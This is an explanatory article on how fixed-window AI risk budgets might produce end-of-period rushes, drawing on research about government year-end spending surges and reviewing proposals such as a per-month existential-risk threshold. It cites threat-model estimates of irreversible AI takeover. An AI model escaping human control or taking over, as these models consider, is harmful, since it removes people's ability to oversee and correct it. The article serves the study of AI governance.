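# Year-end spending surges and what they imply for AI risk budgets with fixed windows

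## What an AI risk budget is and how one could expire

An AI risk budget is a limit on the total probability of catastrophe that a developer of advanced AI, or the whole industry, may incur over a stated period. Catastrophe usually means a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, though some authors also count large economic damage. Training a stronger model uses up some of the budget, and so does each month of running it. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed similar limits to let development continue while keeping the risk within a level chosen in advance.

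Such a limit lets a developer incur only so much risk before a set date. If some of that allowance remains as the date nears, the developer might leave it unused, or it might release a model that it would otherwise have tested for another month, because the allowance is about to expire. This worry comes from public finance, where US federal agencies spend heavily in the last week before their money lapses. Whether it applies to AI depends first on what the limit counts and over what period, and the existing proposals differ on both.

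### Windows, resets and leftovers

Suppose a regulator allows a developer to incur at most a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, and by 1 December the developer has incurred 0.7%. The 1% is the developer's *risk budget*, or *risk allowance*, and the year is the *window* over which the regulator counts risk.

With a *fixed window*, the year runs from 1 January to 31 December and the count then starts again from zero. With a *rolling window*, the year is always the most recent twelve months, so the risk from a release last March drops out of the count this March. Under a fixed window, a developer with a 1% annual budget could incur 1% in the last week of December and another 1% in the first week of January, about 2% in a fortnight, without breaking the rule. A rolling window would forbid this because both weeks fall within the same twelve months.

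The *reset* is the moment a new fixed window opens. At midnight on 31 December, the developer has 0.3% left and receives a new allowance of 1%. If it loses the unused 0.3%, the allowance is an *expiring allowance*, often called "use it or lose it". If the rule permits *carry-over*, the developer starts January with 1.3%, or with 1.15% if only half of the remainder carries over. A fixed window therefore makes an allowance expire only when the rule leaves out carry-over.

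It is also harder to say what "using" a risk allowance means than what using money means. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the danger as a *hazard*, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan divides this into step hazard and state hazard, a distinction taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Step hazard comes from the act of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world, and it builds up for as long as the model stays there.

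The split matters to a developer deciding when to release a model. Suppose a new model adds 0.05% of state hazard a month. If it is released on 1 December, it uses 0.05% of this year's allowance and about 0.6% of next year's, which is more than half of the 1%. A developer that rushed the release to use up leftover allowance would mostly be using next year's. If the risk is nearly all step hazard, the release uses only this year's allowance, which makes it much more like an agency's September contracts. A regulator could get the same effect by counting a model's whole expected lifetime risk on the day of its release.

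### Proposals that come close

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use the word "budget" most directly. They want AI developers to borrow from nuclear power and aviation and start by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed. They suggest that this tolerance can work as a budget that developers "spend" as they build models. A company that prioritizes coding ability, which brings a risk of AI-aided cyberattacks, might allocate more of its budget to that risk.

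Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of how a risk budget determines engineering requirements. Once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must reach a particular level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If it cannot, it has to halt development until it can. The budget is divided among capabilities, though, and hardly at all over time. They write "per year" without saying when the year begins, so it is not clear that they mean a window rather than a rate.

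The nearest thing to a periodic allowance for catastrophe itself is the maximum risk threshold in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Its sample wording is "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". The paper lists the threshold as one of four ways for the US government to slow the most advanced AI work, alongside a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a bar on using recent models to automate AI research. The group thinks the threshold is the best of the four if officials run it competently, but that it needs more preparation and could be hard to run well.

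Third-party assessors with the same access to a company as its employees would measure this. Each assessor would estimate the risk of the company's operations over a specific future period, and the official figure would be a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because nobody can audit an irreversible disaster afterwards. The amount of its allowance that a company has "used" is therefore a forecast, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to press the assessors for low forecasts.

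The 1% comes out of a worked example, and the group stresses that it is highly uncertain about the inputs. Suppose that at full speed AI takes 1.5 years to get from fully automating coding to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose too that this sprint carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that a regime of risk assessments could cut the chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, 18 months make 54 company-months. A risk of 1% in each of them compounds to 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%, which is close to the target. (A risk of 0.94% would hit 40% exactly. On the same reckoning the full-speed 75% comes to about 2.5% per company-month.)

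For a single company, 1% a month compounds to 11.4% a year (1 − 0.99^12 = 0.114). Three companies together would reach about 30% a year. The group itself calls the threshold enormously high and compares it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours.

The monthly figure spreads a 40% total risk target over 18 months. That is how long the sprint would last if nobody slowed it, but the rule is meant to slow it wherever speed is dangerous. If the period stretched to 30 months and all three companies incurred their full 1% every month, the total would be about 60%. The AI Futures Project also notes that the early months would probably carry less risk than the later ones, so the monthly maximum would in practice be above 1%. If it were 2%, for illustration, three companies that incurred the full amount every month for 18 months would reach 66%. Total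 risk would then stay within the 40% target only if companies left much of their allowance unused in the early months, when the rule gives them no reason to do so.

A risk budget could also be measured in computing power. Joel Christoph's article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, proposes a version of the carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them "within a given period". Developers would obtain permits and could trade them. The number of permits each developer needed would depend on a multiplier informed by independent evaluations. If a careful developer had a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one a multiplier of 2, the careless one would need four times as many permits for the same training run.

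This is a budget of risk-adjusted computing power and only loosely a budget of probability; Christoph warns that "compute is not harm". But it lets developers sell spare permits, so they need not start a training run to get value from them. The buyer then uses the permits, so the sale moves the risk to another company rather than removing it.

| Proposal | What counts against the limit | Period | Who measures | Unused allowance |
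|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | Probability of a stated harm, divided among capabilities | Per year, no start date | The developer, with expert estimates and independent reviewers | No rule |
| AI Futures Project | Probability of existential catastrophe, company by company | Per month | Third-party assessors | No rule |
| Christoph | Risk-weighted computing power for high-stakes training, across the industry | "A given period", length open | Metering of computing power, plus independent evaluations for the multiplier | Holders may sell; no rule on saving or expiry |

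As the last column shows, none of these authors proposes an expiring allowance or rules one out. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) does cover unused allowances. It proposes an annual cap on the computing power that companies use to run their models, and would let them save or sell what they do not need. Bornstein and Bedi are concerned with efficiency and energy use, not catastrophe, but their inclusion of carry-over suggests that the other authors have not reached the question yet. The AI Futures Project, for example, says it put its ideas together in under a week.

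### Budgets and ceilings

A *risk ceiling* limits the hazard at every moment, not the total over a period. Staying far below the ceiling in June doesn't change how much room a company has in July, and it leaves no unused allowance that could expire.

The 1% a month can be read as a budget or a ceiling. Gan treats it as a ceiling on the monthly hazard, but the wording about what companies "incur" in a month fits a budget with a one-month window at least as well. If a company makes one release that carries a 0.8% risk on a single day and does nothing else dangerous that month, it stays within the budget but breaks the ceiling. A day's share of 1% a month is about 0.03%, and the release carries about 24 times that.

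Something called a "risk budget" can also be a ceiling, as defined above. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a monitoring system with a "risk budget" that they divide among an AI system's data, hardware and models. They compare the current risk with the budget at every instant, so running safely yesterday does not allow a system more risk today.

Limits in older industries are mostly ceilings too. Besides the aviation figure, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. These limits are rates per hour flown or per plant-year of operation, so an airline that grounds its fleet in November does not gain permission to fly less safely in December.

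The reason to want a budget is that a ceiling controls the total risk only loosely. If H is the hazard summed over time, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so staying just under the ceiling for long enough can raise that probability to almost any level. Gan works through a scenario with an industry-wide ceiling of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and a takeoff period of at most 30 months. Companies that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's simulated risks are far lower, at 8% or less for a policy that puts safety research first, but the policy keeps them low, not the ceiling. Gan points out that a budget on cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly. However, it would also create a balance that could be used up or expire.

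### Whether any such budget is in force

As of early December 2026, no government or AI developer is known to operate a fixed-window risk budget for AI catastrophe. The most prominent recent US commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, contains no allowance that could lapse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes their commitments as voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on racing between companies, adds that the accord has no penalties and puts no limit on speed.

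Companies' own safety policies work differently too. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which commit the company to apply certain safeguards or hold a model back when it becomes able to do something dangerous. Criteria for the total risk across all dangers are often absent or implicit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to apply criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, but it lets them express their estimates in words such as "moderate", which can't be subtracted from a numerical budget such as 1%.

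A further obstacle is that many developers now assess marginal risk, the extra danger relative to a baseline that may be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when baselines shift, absolute risk can climb across the industry while each release looks like a small step. A budget would need the absolute figure for each company. The AI Futures Project concedes that current outside assessments fall short of providing this, citing a risk report by the evaluation group METR that contains no quantitative risk estimates.

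## Theory of why an expiring allowance is spent late and on worse things

An agency that loses its unspent money at the end of the fiscal year has a good reason to spend its whole budget, but not necessarily to spend it late, since spending evenly through the year would also use up the money. Eichenauer (2016), in *December fever in public finance*, raises this problem with the usual "use it or lose it" explanation of the *year-end surge*, the rise in spending just before a budget window closes. Agencies must also have some reason to hold money back in the early months.

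In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) gave the first formal explanation. They argue that agencies hold money back because they don't know what they will need it for later.

### The two-period model

Liebman and Mahoney divide the fiscal year into two six-month periods. Congress gives an agency an expiring budget B at the start of the year. Spending x in one period produces a value of a·v(x). The function v rises with x but has *diminishing returns*, meaning each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

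The multiplier a measures how useful money is in each half. A flu outbreak would raise it for a health agency, and a fall in construction prices would raise it for an agency that puts up buildings. The agency learns the value of a for each half only when that half begins. Both values come from the same distribution, so on average money is equally useful in the two halves.

In the first half, the agency knows a₁ and chooses its spending x₁ to maximize

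a₁v(x₁) + E[a₂v(B − x₁)],

where E is the average over the values a₂ might take. It keeps spending until one more dollar is worth the same now as it would be worth, on average, if it waited. In symbols, a₁v′(x₁) = E[a₂]v′(B − x₁), where v′ is the value of one more dollar before the multiplier.

In the second half, the agency spends all its remaining money, however low a₂ turns out to be, because any purchase is worth something to it and returned money is worth nothing.

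Liebman and Mahoney's Proposition 1 is that, on average, the agency spends more in the second half of the year than in the first. They compare the money it holds back to a rainy-day fund. This is called *precautionary saving*, an idea from research on households, which save because their future income is uncertain. The agency knows its budget for the year, but is uncertain how valuable its spending will be later in the year.

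Proposition 2 is that quality, defined as value per dollar spent, is lower on average in the second half of the year. One reason is that the agency spends more in the second six months than in the first, and returns diminish. Another is that the agency can match only its early spending to its needs, spending a lot when a₁ is high and little when it is low. Later it spends whatever is left, whether or not there is a good use for it.

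Diminishing returns can have two causes in a real agency. The agency may fund its best projects first and keep the weaker ones in reserve, or it may have a fixed number of contracting staff, who give each contract less attention when there are many to sign. Liebman and Mahoney (2010) observe in an early draft that either would be enough to make year-end spending worse. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, draws a similar distinction between having no useful purpose left for the money and having no time to spend it well. An AI developer could run into either problem if it had only weak models left to release or too few people to test its models.

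### An example with numbers

Suppose the value of spending x is a√x, where a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and the budget is 100. The average a is 1, so the agency spends x₁ = 100a₁²/(1 + a₁²) in the first half.

| First-half a | Spent in first half | Left for second half | Value of last unit if second-half a is 0.5 | Value of last unit if second-half a is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 0.028 | 0.084 |
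| 1.5 | 69.2 | 30.8 | 0.045 | 0.135 |

The agency spends 44.6 in the first half on average, which leaves 55.4 for the second. It spends 30 less than an even split of 50 and 50 in a poor first half, but only 19.2 more in a good one. The cut is larger because a purchase is worth twice as much on average if it waits out a poor first half, but only one and a half times as much if the agency makes it during a good one instead of waiting.

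Value per unit spent falls from 0.165 in the first half to 0.131 in the second. If the agency had spent 50 in each half, it would have got 0.141 per unit in both. Most of the gap therefore comes from unusually good spending early on, and the rest from bad spending later. Total value is higher with the surge (14.6) than with the even split (14.1). The agency is planning sensibly given that its budget expires, and a rule forcing it to spend evenly would slightly lower the total.

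Lower-quality spending is also not necessarily wasteful. Liebman and Mahoney call spending *wasteful* when one more dollar is worth less to the agency than the *social cost of funds*, which is what the dollar would be worth if Congress had not given it to the agency. If that cost is 0.073 per unit, the last unit spent in the second half is wasteful whenever the second-half *a* is 0.5, which happens half the time.

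When a is 0.5, only the first 11.7 units are worth their cost. An agency that enters a poor second half with 80 units therefore wastes about 68 of them, and one that enters with 30.8 wastes about 19. Across good and bad years, second-half waste averages about 22 units out of every 100. First-half waste averages about 4 units. An agency that draws 0.5 at the start already expects to have more money than it can use well, so it spends 20 units when only 11.7 are worth the cost.

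At a cost of 0.073, a budget of 100 is still the best Congress can choose. A smaller budget would reduce the waste in poor years, but it would leave the agency short in good years by at least as much.

### Other explanations for the surge

One alternative is the *ratchet effect*, the fear that leaving money unspent will lead to a smaller budget next time. Hansard (1965), the official record of the British Parliament, records that in April 1965 the MP Tom Driberg told the prime minister that departments sometimes spent money unnecessarily as the financial year ended, because they feared Treasury pressure to reduce their later estimates.

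If the ratchet effect drives spending, agencies should leave almost nothing unspent, and the pressure to spend should be greatest where last year's spending is the starting point for next year's budget. Letting agencies keep their leftovers would not remove that pressure if they expected the next budget to shrink in response. But like plain expiry, the ratchet effect explains why an agency would spend everything, not why it would wait until September.

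Eichenauer adds that the fear is widespread among officials, although no evidence supports it. Liebman and Mahoney leave the ratchet out of their model, in which Congress can infer from a surge only that money was less useful early in the year than the agency would normally expect. Congress can't infer how much the agency needs overall. A regulator watching an AI developer might be less careful and treat unused risk allowance as proof that the developer could manage with less.

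Procrastination explains the timing. Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, argues that civil servants delay spending because spending well takes effort, which they would rather put off. Their managers judge them partly on whether they have used the year's budget, so they rush as the year ends. This would produce a surge even if everyone knew in October exactly what they needed. It would also produce one if leftovers did not expire, because managers would still judge them on each year's spending.

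In *Putting it off for later*, a plain-language summary of the work, Baumann gives three pieces of evidence against precautionary saving:

- The UK began letting departments carry money over in 1998–99, and the surge did not seem to change.
- Among Northern Ireland departments between 2008 and 2013, those with the least uncertainty had the largest surges, where precautionary saving would predict the smallest.
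- To explain surges of the observed size, departments' needs would have to be many times less predictable than inflation or unemployment.

The Northern Ireland result is the most direct challenge to Liebman and Mahoney, though it comes from the departments of one small government. The argument about predictability is weaker, because a single department's need for a particular contract could easily be harder to forecast than a national average. Eichenauer also suggests that a risk-averse agency would save as much even if it faced less uncertainty.

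The size of a surge is also not enough to determine how much uncertainty caused it. In the online appendix to their published paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) explain that a large surge could come from a lot of uncertainty with mildly diminishing returns, or from little uncertainty with steeply diminishing returns. They distinguish the two by fitting their model to the measured fall in project quality as well as to the surge, so their estimate of uncertainty is reliable only if the quality ratings are.

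Liebman and Mahoney test a different version of the procrastination theory, in which the officials who put things off also manage contracts badly, so poor contracts pile up in September because of who signs them. When they compared projects from the same contracting office, year-end projects were still worse by a similar amount. This counts against the idea that bad offices cause the fall in quality, but not against Baumann's version, in which good officials leave their work until the end and then have to hurry.

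An agency might also delay purchases whose timing hardly matters. A department that needs new office furniture at some point in the year loses little by waiting until September to see whether something urgent comes up, then buying the furniture if the money is still there. Spending then surges without falling in quality, because the furniture is worth as much per dollar in September as in March. A surge alone therefore doesn't show that an agency is spending badly.

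Liebman and Mahoney say they seriously considered this explanation. It could explain why year-end projects are worse only if the purchases that can wait also happened to be worse. In that case, comparing projects of the same type should have shrunk the drop in quality, but the drop grew slightly. Timing can also depend on how long projects take to plan. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes Fichtner's testimony to a US Senate hearing that quick projects naturally slip to the end of the year when others need months of preparation.

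Eichenauer's own explanation is weak planning. An agency needs skilled staff, decent software and up-to-date accounts to finish the year with a balance of exactly zero, and one without them discovers late that it has money left. If so, better-run governments should have smaller surges. Eichenauer finds that pattern in the payments of 27 OECD countries to World Bank funds from 2002 to 2013, and finds no clear evidence for or against either precautionary saving or procrastination. These payments are an unusual kind of spending, though, because a donor country counts the money as spent when it reaches the fund, which may not pay it out to projects until much later.

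More than one of these explanations could be true of the same agency, but they lead to different remedies. Letting agencies keep unspent money should help if they are saving for emergencies, but should do little if they are procrastinating. For procrastination, Baumann proposes a charge on spending, with the charge rising during the year.

### What the result needs

Liebman and Mahoney's result depends on four assumptions, and an AI risk budget would not necessarily meet them all.

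**The allowance expires.** In the longer version of their model, Liebman and Mahoney find that the surge and the fall in quality both disappear if the agency can keep unspent money and Congress does not cut the next budget to match. The budget must also be a firm limit, since an agency that could easily get more money in June would have little need for a rainy-day fund.

The theory also assumes that each purchase counts against only one year's budget. Liebman and Mahoney date spending by the day the agency signs the contract, even for a weapons system that will last for decades. The state hazard of an AI model would violate this assumption because it also counts against later years' budgets.

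**The agency is uncertain about later opportunities.** It learns how useful money is only as the year goes on. If the agency in the example knew both values of a at the start, it would spend 50, 10 or 90 in the first half, depending on how the two halves compared. The average would be 50, with no surge and no fall in quality.

The two-period version leaves out part of the value of waiting. The agency will spend its leftovers in the second period whatever a₂ is, so only the average of a₂ affects how much it saves. It would save the same amount if a₂ were certain to be 1. With three periods, uncertainty also affects saving, because an agency with money left in the second period can still choose between spending it and waiting. If the example had three periods of four months and a were 1 in the first, the agency would spend 31.9 of its 100 in that period, compared with 33.3 if it knew that a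 would stay at 1 all year.

**Returns diminish within each period.** If every unit spent within a half were worth the same, the agency in the example would spend all 100 in a good first half and nothing in a poor one. Average spending would be 50 in each half, so there would be no surge. Quality would still fall, from 1.5 per unit to 1, because the agency would spend early only when a was high.

The surge is certain only if returns diminish fairly steeply. Liebman and Mahoney's proof assumes that first-half spending rises ever more slowly as a₁ increases, which does not follow from diminishing returns alone. With square-root returns, the surge occurs for any distribution of a that averages 1, because the share spent early, a₁²/(1 + a₁²), is never more than a₁/2 and so averages at most one half.

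The surge can reverse when returns diminish more slowly. Suppose spending x is worth a·x^0.9, where a is 1.1 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise. The agency then spends about 65 of its 100 in the first half, on average. Someone who usually has good uses for an allowance, and whose returns barely diminish, may use most of it early. Value per unit still falls, from 0.717 in the first half to 0.693 in the second, so Proposition 2 can hold even where Proposition 1 fails.

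**An agency gains nothing by returning unspent money.** Suppose the agency in the square-root example received credit for each unit it returned, equal to the unit's social cost of 0.073. In a poor second half, it would spend only 11.7 units and return the rest. It would also save slightly more in the first half, since the savings could no longer go to waste. On average, it would spend 35.7 units in the first half and 38.0 in the second, and return 26.3 to Congress. Most of the surge would disappear even though the budget still expired, and value per unit would fall only from 0.187 to 0.178.

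## Records of government spending at the end of the fiscal year

Liebman and Mahoney's model predicts that agencies will spend more as the fiscal year closes and get less for their money. For a long time, nobody could test this properly in the United States. In 1998 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to examine the previous year's spending by quarter, but too many agencies had not filed their reports. It still concluded that reforms had probably reduced the problem. Liebman and Mahoney had better data because the government began putting its contract records online in December 2007.

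### The last week of September

The US federal fiscal year ends on 30 September. Most federal spending can't surge much before then, because 65% goes to mandatory programmes and interest and another 13% pays federal employees. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked only at what agencies buy from private suppliers, which came to $538 billion in 2009, or 15.3% of federal spending. Their data cover 14.6 million contracts from fiscal years 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The Defense Department accounts for 70% of that amount.

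Agencies spent 8.7% of their contract money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. An even spread would have put 1.9% in each week, so they spent about $29 billion a year more in that week than they would have under an even spread. They spent 16.5% in the last month. Every major agency had a surge, but the size varied widely. The Transportation Department spent 3.6% of its contract money in the last week, and the State Department spent 20.4%.

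The surge also depended on what agencies were buying:

| Purchase | Share of spending in last month | Share of spending in last week |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of buildings and facilities | 40.9% | 28.6% |
| Maintenance and repair of buildings | 34.8% | 20.1% |
| Furniture | 37.3% | 18.4% |
| Computing equipment | 29.2% | 14.9% |
| Research and development | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Aircraft and airframe parts | 5.7% | 2.9% |
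| Fuels, lubricants, oils and waxes | 13.2% | 0.7% |

The law explains part of this pattern. An agency may use a year's money only for a genuine need of that year, so it can't order next winter's fuel in September. It can replace its computers or mend a roof, because it can nearly always point to a current need. Weapons programmes have long planning horizons and more flexible funding, so their managers have little reason to rush. The surge is largest where officials can choose when to buy and defend that choice.

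A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that he got a call every 30 September at 9 p.m. Pacific time, just after the fiscal year had ended on the East Coast. The caller wanted to know whether the officer could spend some money in the three hours he had left. The contract records that Liebman and Mahoney tested are consistent with this account. For contracts under $100,000, the level at which stricter oversight begins, the last day's share of annual spending is 75% higher in the Pacific time zone than in the Eastern. There is almost no gap for larger contracts or during the rest of the last week. Contracts under $100,000 make up only 6.4% of all the spending, so the calls don't move much money, but seasonal need is unlikely to explain why western offices buy more on that one day.

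Late budgets make the surge bigger. Congress did not finish its annual spending bills on time in any year from 2000 to 2009. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that a delay of ten weeks, roughly the average, adds 2 percentage points to the last quarter's share of contract spending, from a base of about 27%, and 1 point to the last month's share, from about 15%. These estimates use only 20 observations (defence and civilian spending in each of ten years), but they make sense because an agency that learns its budget in December has less time to plan that fiscal year's purchases.

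Spending also jumps in the first week of October, to 4.0% of the year's total. Liebman and Mahoney attribute most of this to building leases and to service contracts that restart each year. Other purchases run at 3.1% in that week, still above an even share. October is a poor test of whether agencies rush to spend a new allowance when it arrives. Agencies usually start the year on stopgap funding at the previous year's level because the spending bills are late, so they do not yet have their full allowance.

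### Fiscal years 2025 and 2026

Spending still surges at the end of the fiscal year. Open the Books' *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners* reports that the Defense Department spent $93.4 billion on grants and contracts in September 2025, the most any federal agency had spent in a month since at least 2008. It spent $50.1 billion of this in the last five working days. Open the Books is a watchdog group that The Fiscal Times' *The Pentagon’s $93 Billion ‘Use It or Lose It’ September* (2026) describes as conservative.

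These are huge sums, but the Pentagon's whole year was huge. According to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026), its unclassified contracts for fiscal 2025 came to $521 billion, also a record. September therefore took about 18% of the year's total and the last five working days just under 10%. In Liebman and Mahoney's data, the Defense Department spent 16.0% in the last month and 8.6% in the last week. The surge was about as steep in 2025 as it had been two decades earlier, and most of the record came from the larger total. (Even the small increase in the shares may not be real, because the watchdog's figures include grants and Bloomberg Government's total does not.)

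A 2025 law gave the Pentagon roughly $152 billion for a range of defence projects. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that the department had to put this money under contract by the end of September, when fiscal 2026 closed, or lose part of it. Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026) estimates that the department committed $60 billion of it from late July onwards. The money had been available for more than a year, but the department committed about two-fifths of it in the last two months.

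Total federal contract spending for fiscal 2026 was on course to pass $1 trillion for the first time, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026). The Pentagon publishes its contract data after a 90-day delay, so as of early December 2026 outsiders cannot yet compare spending in September 2026 with spending in earlier Septembers.

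### How the late projects turned out

Examples like the lobster and high-end furniture that Open the Books complains about cannot establish whether late spending is worse on average. To study that question, Liebman and Mahoney used the IT Dashboard, a public website that has tracked the government's major computing projects since June 2009. It listed 761 projects in March 2010. They dropped 73 with missing data and two, worth $45.5 billion and $19.5 billion, that were so large they would have dominated the results. That left 686 projects with planned spending of $130 billion. They counted a project as late if the agency signed its first contract in the last seven days of September, and 14% of the projects met that definition.

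Each project has an overall score from 0 to 10, which combines three ratings:

- **Cost.** A project gets 10 if its costs are within 5% of the plan, 9 if they are within 10%, and so on down to zero. Coming in under budget loses as many points as going over.
- **Schedule.** A project gets 10 if it is no more than 30 days late on average, 5 if it is 30 to 90 days late, and 0 beyond that.
- **The chief information officer's evaluation.** The agency's chief information officer (CIO) judges the risk that the project will fail to meet its goals, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the website converts to 0 to 10.

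The overall score is the average of the three, or the CIO's mark if that is lower.

In the last week of the year, agencies committed 48.7% of their project spending to projects with scores in the bottom two of five bands, compared with 8.6% during the rest of the year. When Liebman and Mahoney controlled for various combinations of year, agency and project type, the odds of a lower score were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for last-week spending. If an ordinary project had a 10% chance of falling below some score, a last-week project would have a 20% to 38% chance. In a simpler regression, last-week scores were one point lower out of ten.

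All of these estimates give more weight to expensive projects, and a few very large late projects had very low scores. When Liebman and Mahoney counted every project equally, the odds of a lower score were about 1.8 times higher for late projects. For projects below the median cost of $62 million, they were about 1.7 times higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, mistakenly states that about 26% of last-week projects had the lowest scores, compared with 3% of others. Those figures match the working paper's shares of spending, while the shares of projects were 8.5% and 2.9%.

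### Other reasons for the low scores

Liebman and Mahoney largely ruled out bad contracting offices as the cause of the low scores. They also doubted that the scores came from contractors rushing to close sales before their own fiscal years ended, because few private firms share the government's fiscal year.

The CIOs themselves could be the problem. If they remember which projects came out of the September rush and mark them down for it, the low scores reveal nothing about quality. Liebman and Mahoney compared CIOs who had been at their agency for more than three years, and were more likely to remember, with newer ones. Late projects scored worse under both, and they conclude that memory is unlikely to explain the result. This test is weaker than it sounds. The odds of a lower score were about 14 times higher under the long-serving CIOs and 3.6 times higher under the newer ones, which is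 the direction the memory explanation predicts, although both estimates are too rough to establish a difference. (The working paper's text and its table also disagree about which group is larger, so the labels may be the wrong way round.)

The website also listed only projects that were still running. Liebman and Mahoney expect this to hide part of the drop, since agencies would have cancelled the worst year-end projects and finished the best ones from earlier in the year. They tried to correct for this with a fuller list of about 3,800 projects. The estimated drop grew from 1.0 points to about 1.6, but the margin of error included both figures.

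The biggest weakness is that year-end projects scored lower only on the CIO's evaluation. Liebman and Mahoney found no statistically significant evidence that these projects did worse on cost or schedule. They point out that agencies can reset their targets after missing them, so a project that has slipped repeatedly may look punctual, though the CIO would know about the delays. That is plausible, but the best-known evidence of poor year-end spending still consists of officials' opinions about unfinished computing projects, collected at a single date.

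If the drop is real, rushing seems to be part of the reason. In data on contracts of all kinds from 2004 to 2009, agencies were no more likely to skip competition in the last week of the fiscal year, but competitions more often drew only one bidder. The share of spending on these single-bidder contracts rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 20%. Agencies were also less likely to use contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, which often need extra layers of approval. Liebman and Mahoney cannot separate the effect of rushing from the effect of agencies leaving their weakest projects until last.

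Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste*, later examined 208 projects on the same website from fiscal years 2014 to 2017 and did not find the drop. The 57 projects that began in September had an average CIO rating of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for the other 151. Timing had almost no correlation with cost or schedule overruns.

Their method is cruder. They compared the whole last month with the rest of the year, gave small and large projects equal weight, and did not control for agency or project type. Liebman and Mahoney also found a smaller drop in ratings when they looked at the whole last month, and again when they weighted projects equally. These differences would explain a smaller drop, but not why the September projects had slightly better ratings. Some of the data are also plainly wrong, including one entry with a cost overrun of 86 million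 percent.

Fichtner and Albanese also doubt the CIO ratings, citing a 2016 GAO review in which 19 of 25 programmes carried more risk than their CIO ratings implied. That criticism applies at least as much to Liebman and Mahoney, whose result depends on those ratings. Their study is still the more careful of the two, but its 2.2-to-5.6 range is not a settled measure of how much worse late spending is.

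### Other countries

Governments elsewhere have year-end surges too. In Canada, where the fiscal year ends on 31 March, the minister in charge of the Treasury Board has called the surge "March Madness". The German word for it is *Dezemberfieber*, or December fever, which Pappenheim (1997), in *Der Haushaltszyklus und das "Dezemberfieber"*, attributes to the ratchet effect. In Australia, where the fiscal year ends on 30 June, The Canberra Times' *Everyone except the government knows about the public service's end-of-budget-year splurge* reports that agencies approved over three times as much spending in May and June as in other months, though the newspaper admits that its test was imperfect.

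Not every country has a year-end surge, and the size of a surge depends on how one measures spending. *Do governments go Christmas shopping*, from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), finds that December spikes in the bank's region tend to be larger where government is less effective, and that Poland has none. It also lists the United States among the countries without a spike, which seems to contradict the contract records. Both are probably right, because procurement is only about 15% of US federal spending, so its September surge would raise that month's share of the total by little more than one percentage point. Agencies also pay later for much of what they order in September, so a surge in orders may not appear as a surge in payments.

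Germany provides better evidence on quality than the IT ratings because researchers there could observe whether people found work. In *End-of-Year Spending and the Long-Run Employment Effects*, Fitzenberger, Furdas and Sajons (2016) studied training programmes for unemployed people in the 1980s and early 1990s. Budget rules led officials to put extra people into training to use up money. Those who got a place only for this reason did not benefit, while trainees as a whole seem to have gained modestly in the long run. Officials were filling places with people the training did not help, so the training itself was not necessarily worse at the end of the year.

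The quality of spending can also fall without much of a surge. *Quality of year‐end spending and risk–return trade‐off*, by Kwon and Pyo, examines how South Korea's policy of making agencies spend early in the year affected public financing for small and medium-sized firms. The year-end spikes shrank, but firms financed near a deadline still had lower sales growth than those financed at other times, because the financing agencies moved towards safer investments with lower returns. So spending that achieves less can also be less risky. That difference is crucial for a limit on catastrophic risk, since a developer that used up its leftover allowance on a dull but safe model would do little harm.

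Spending may also surge without any fall in quality. Eichenauer suggests that late payments to World Bank funds may be no less efficient than early ones, since the money can stay in the fund until a good project comes along. The effect on quality depends on whether the deadline applies to the final use of the money or only to an intermediate step.

### Companies without expiring budgets

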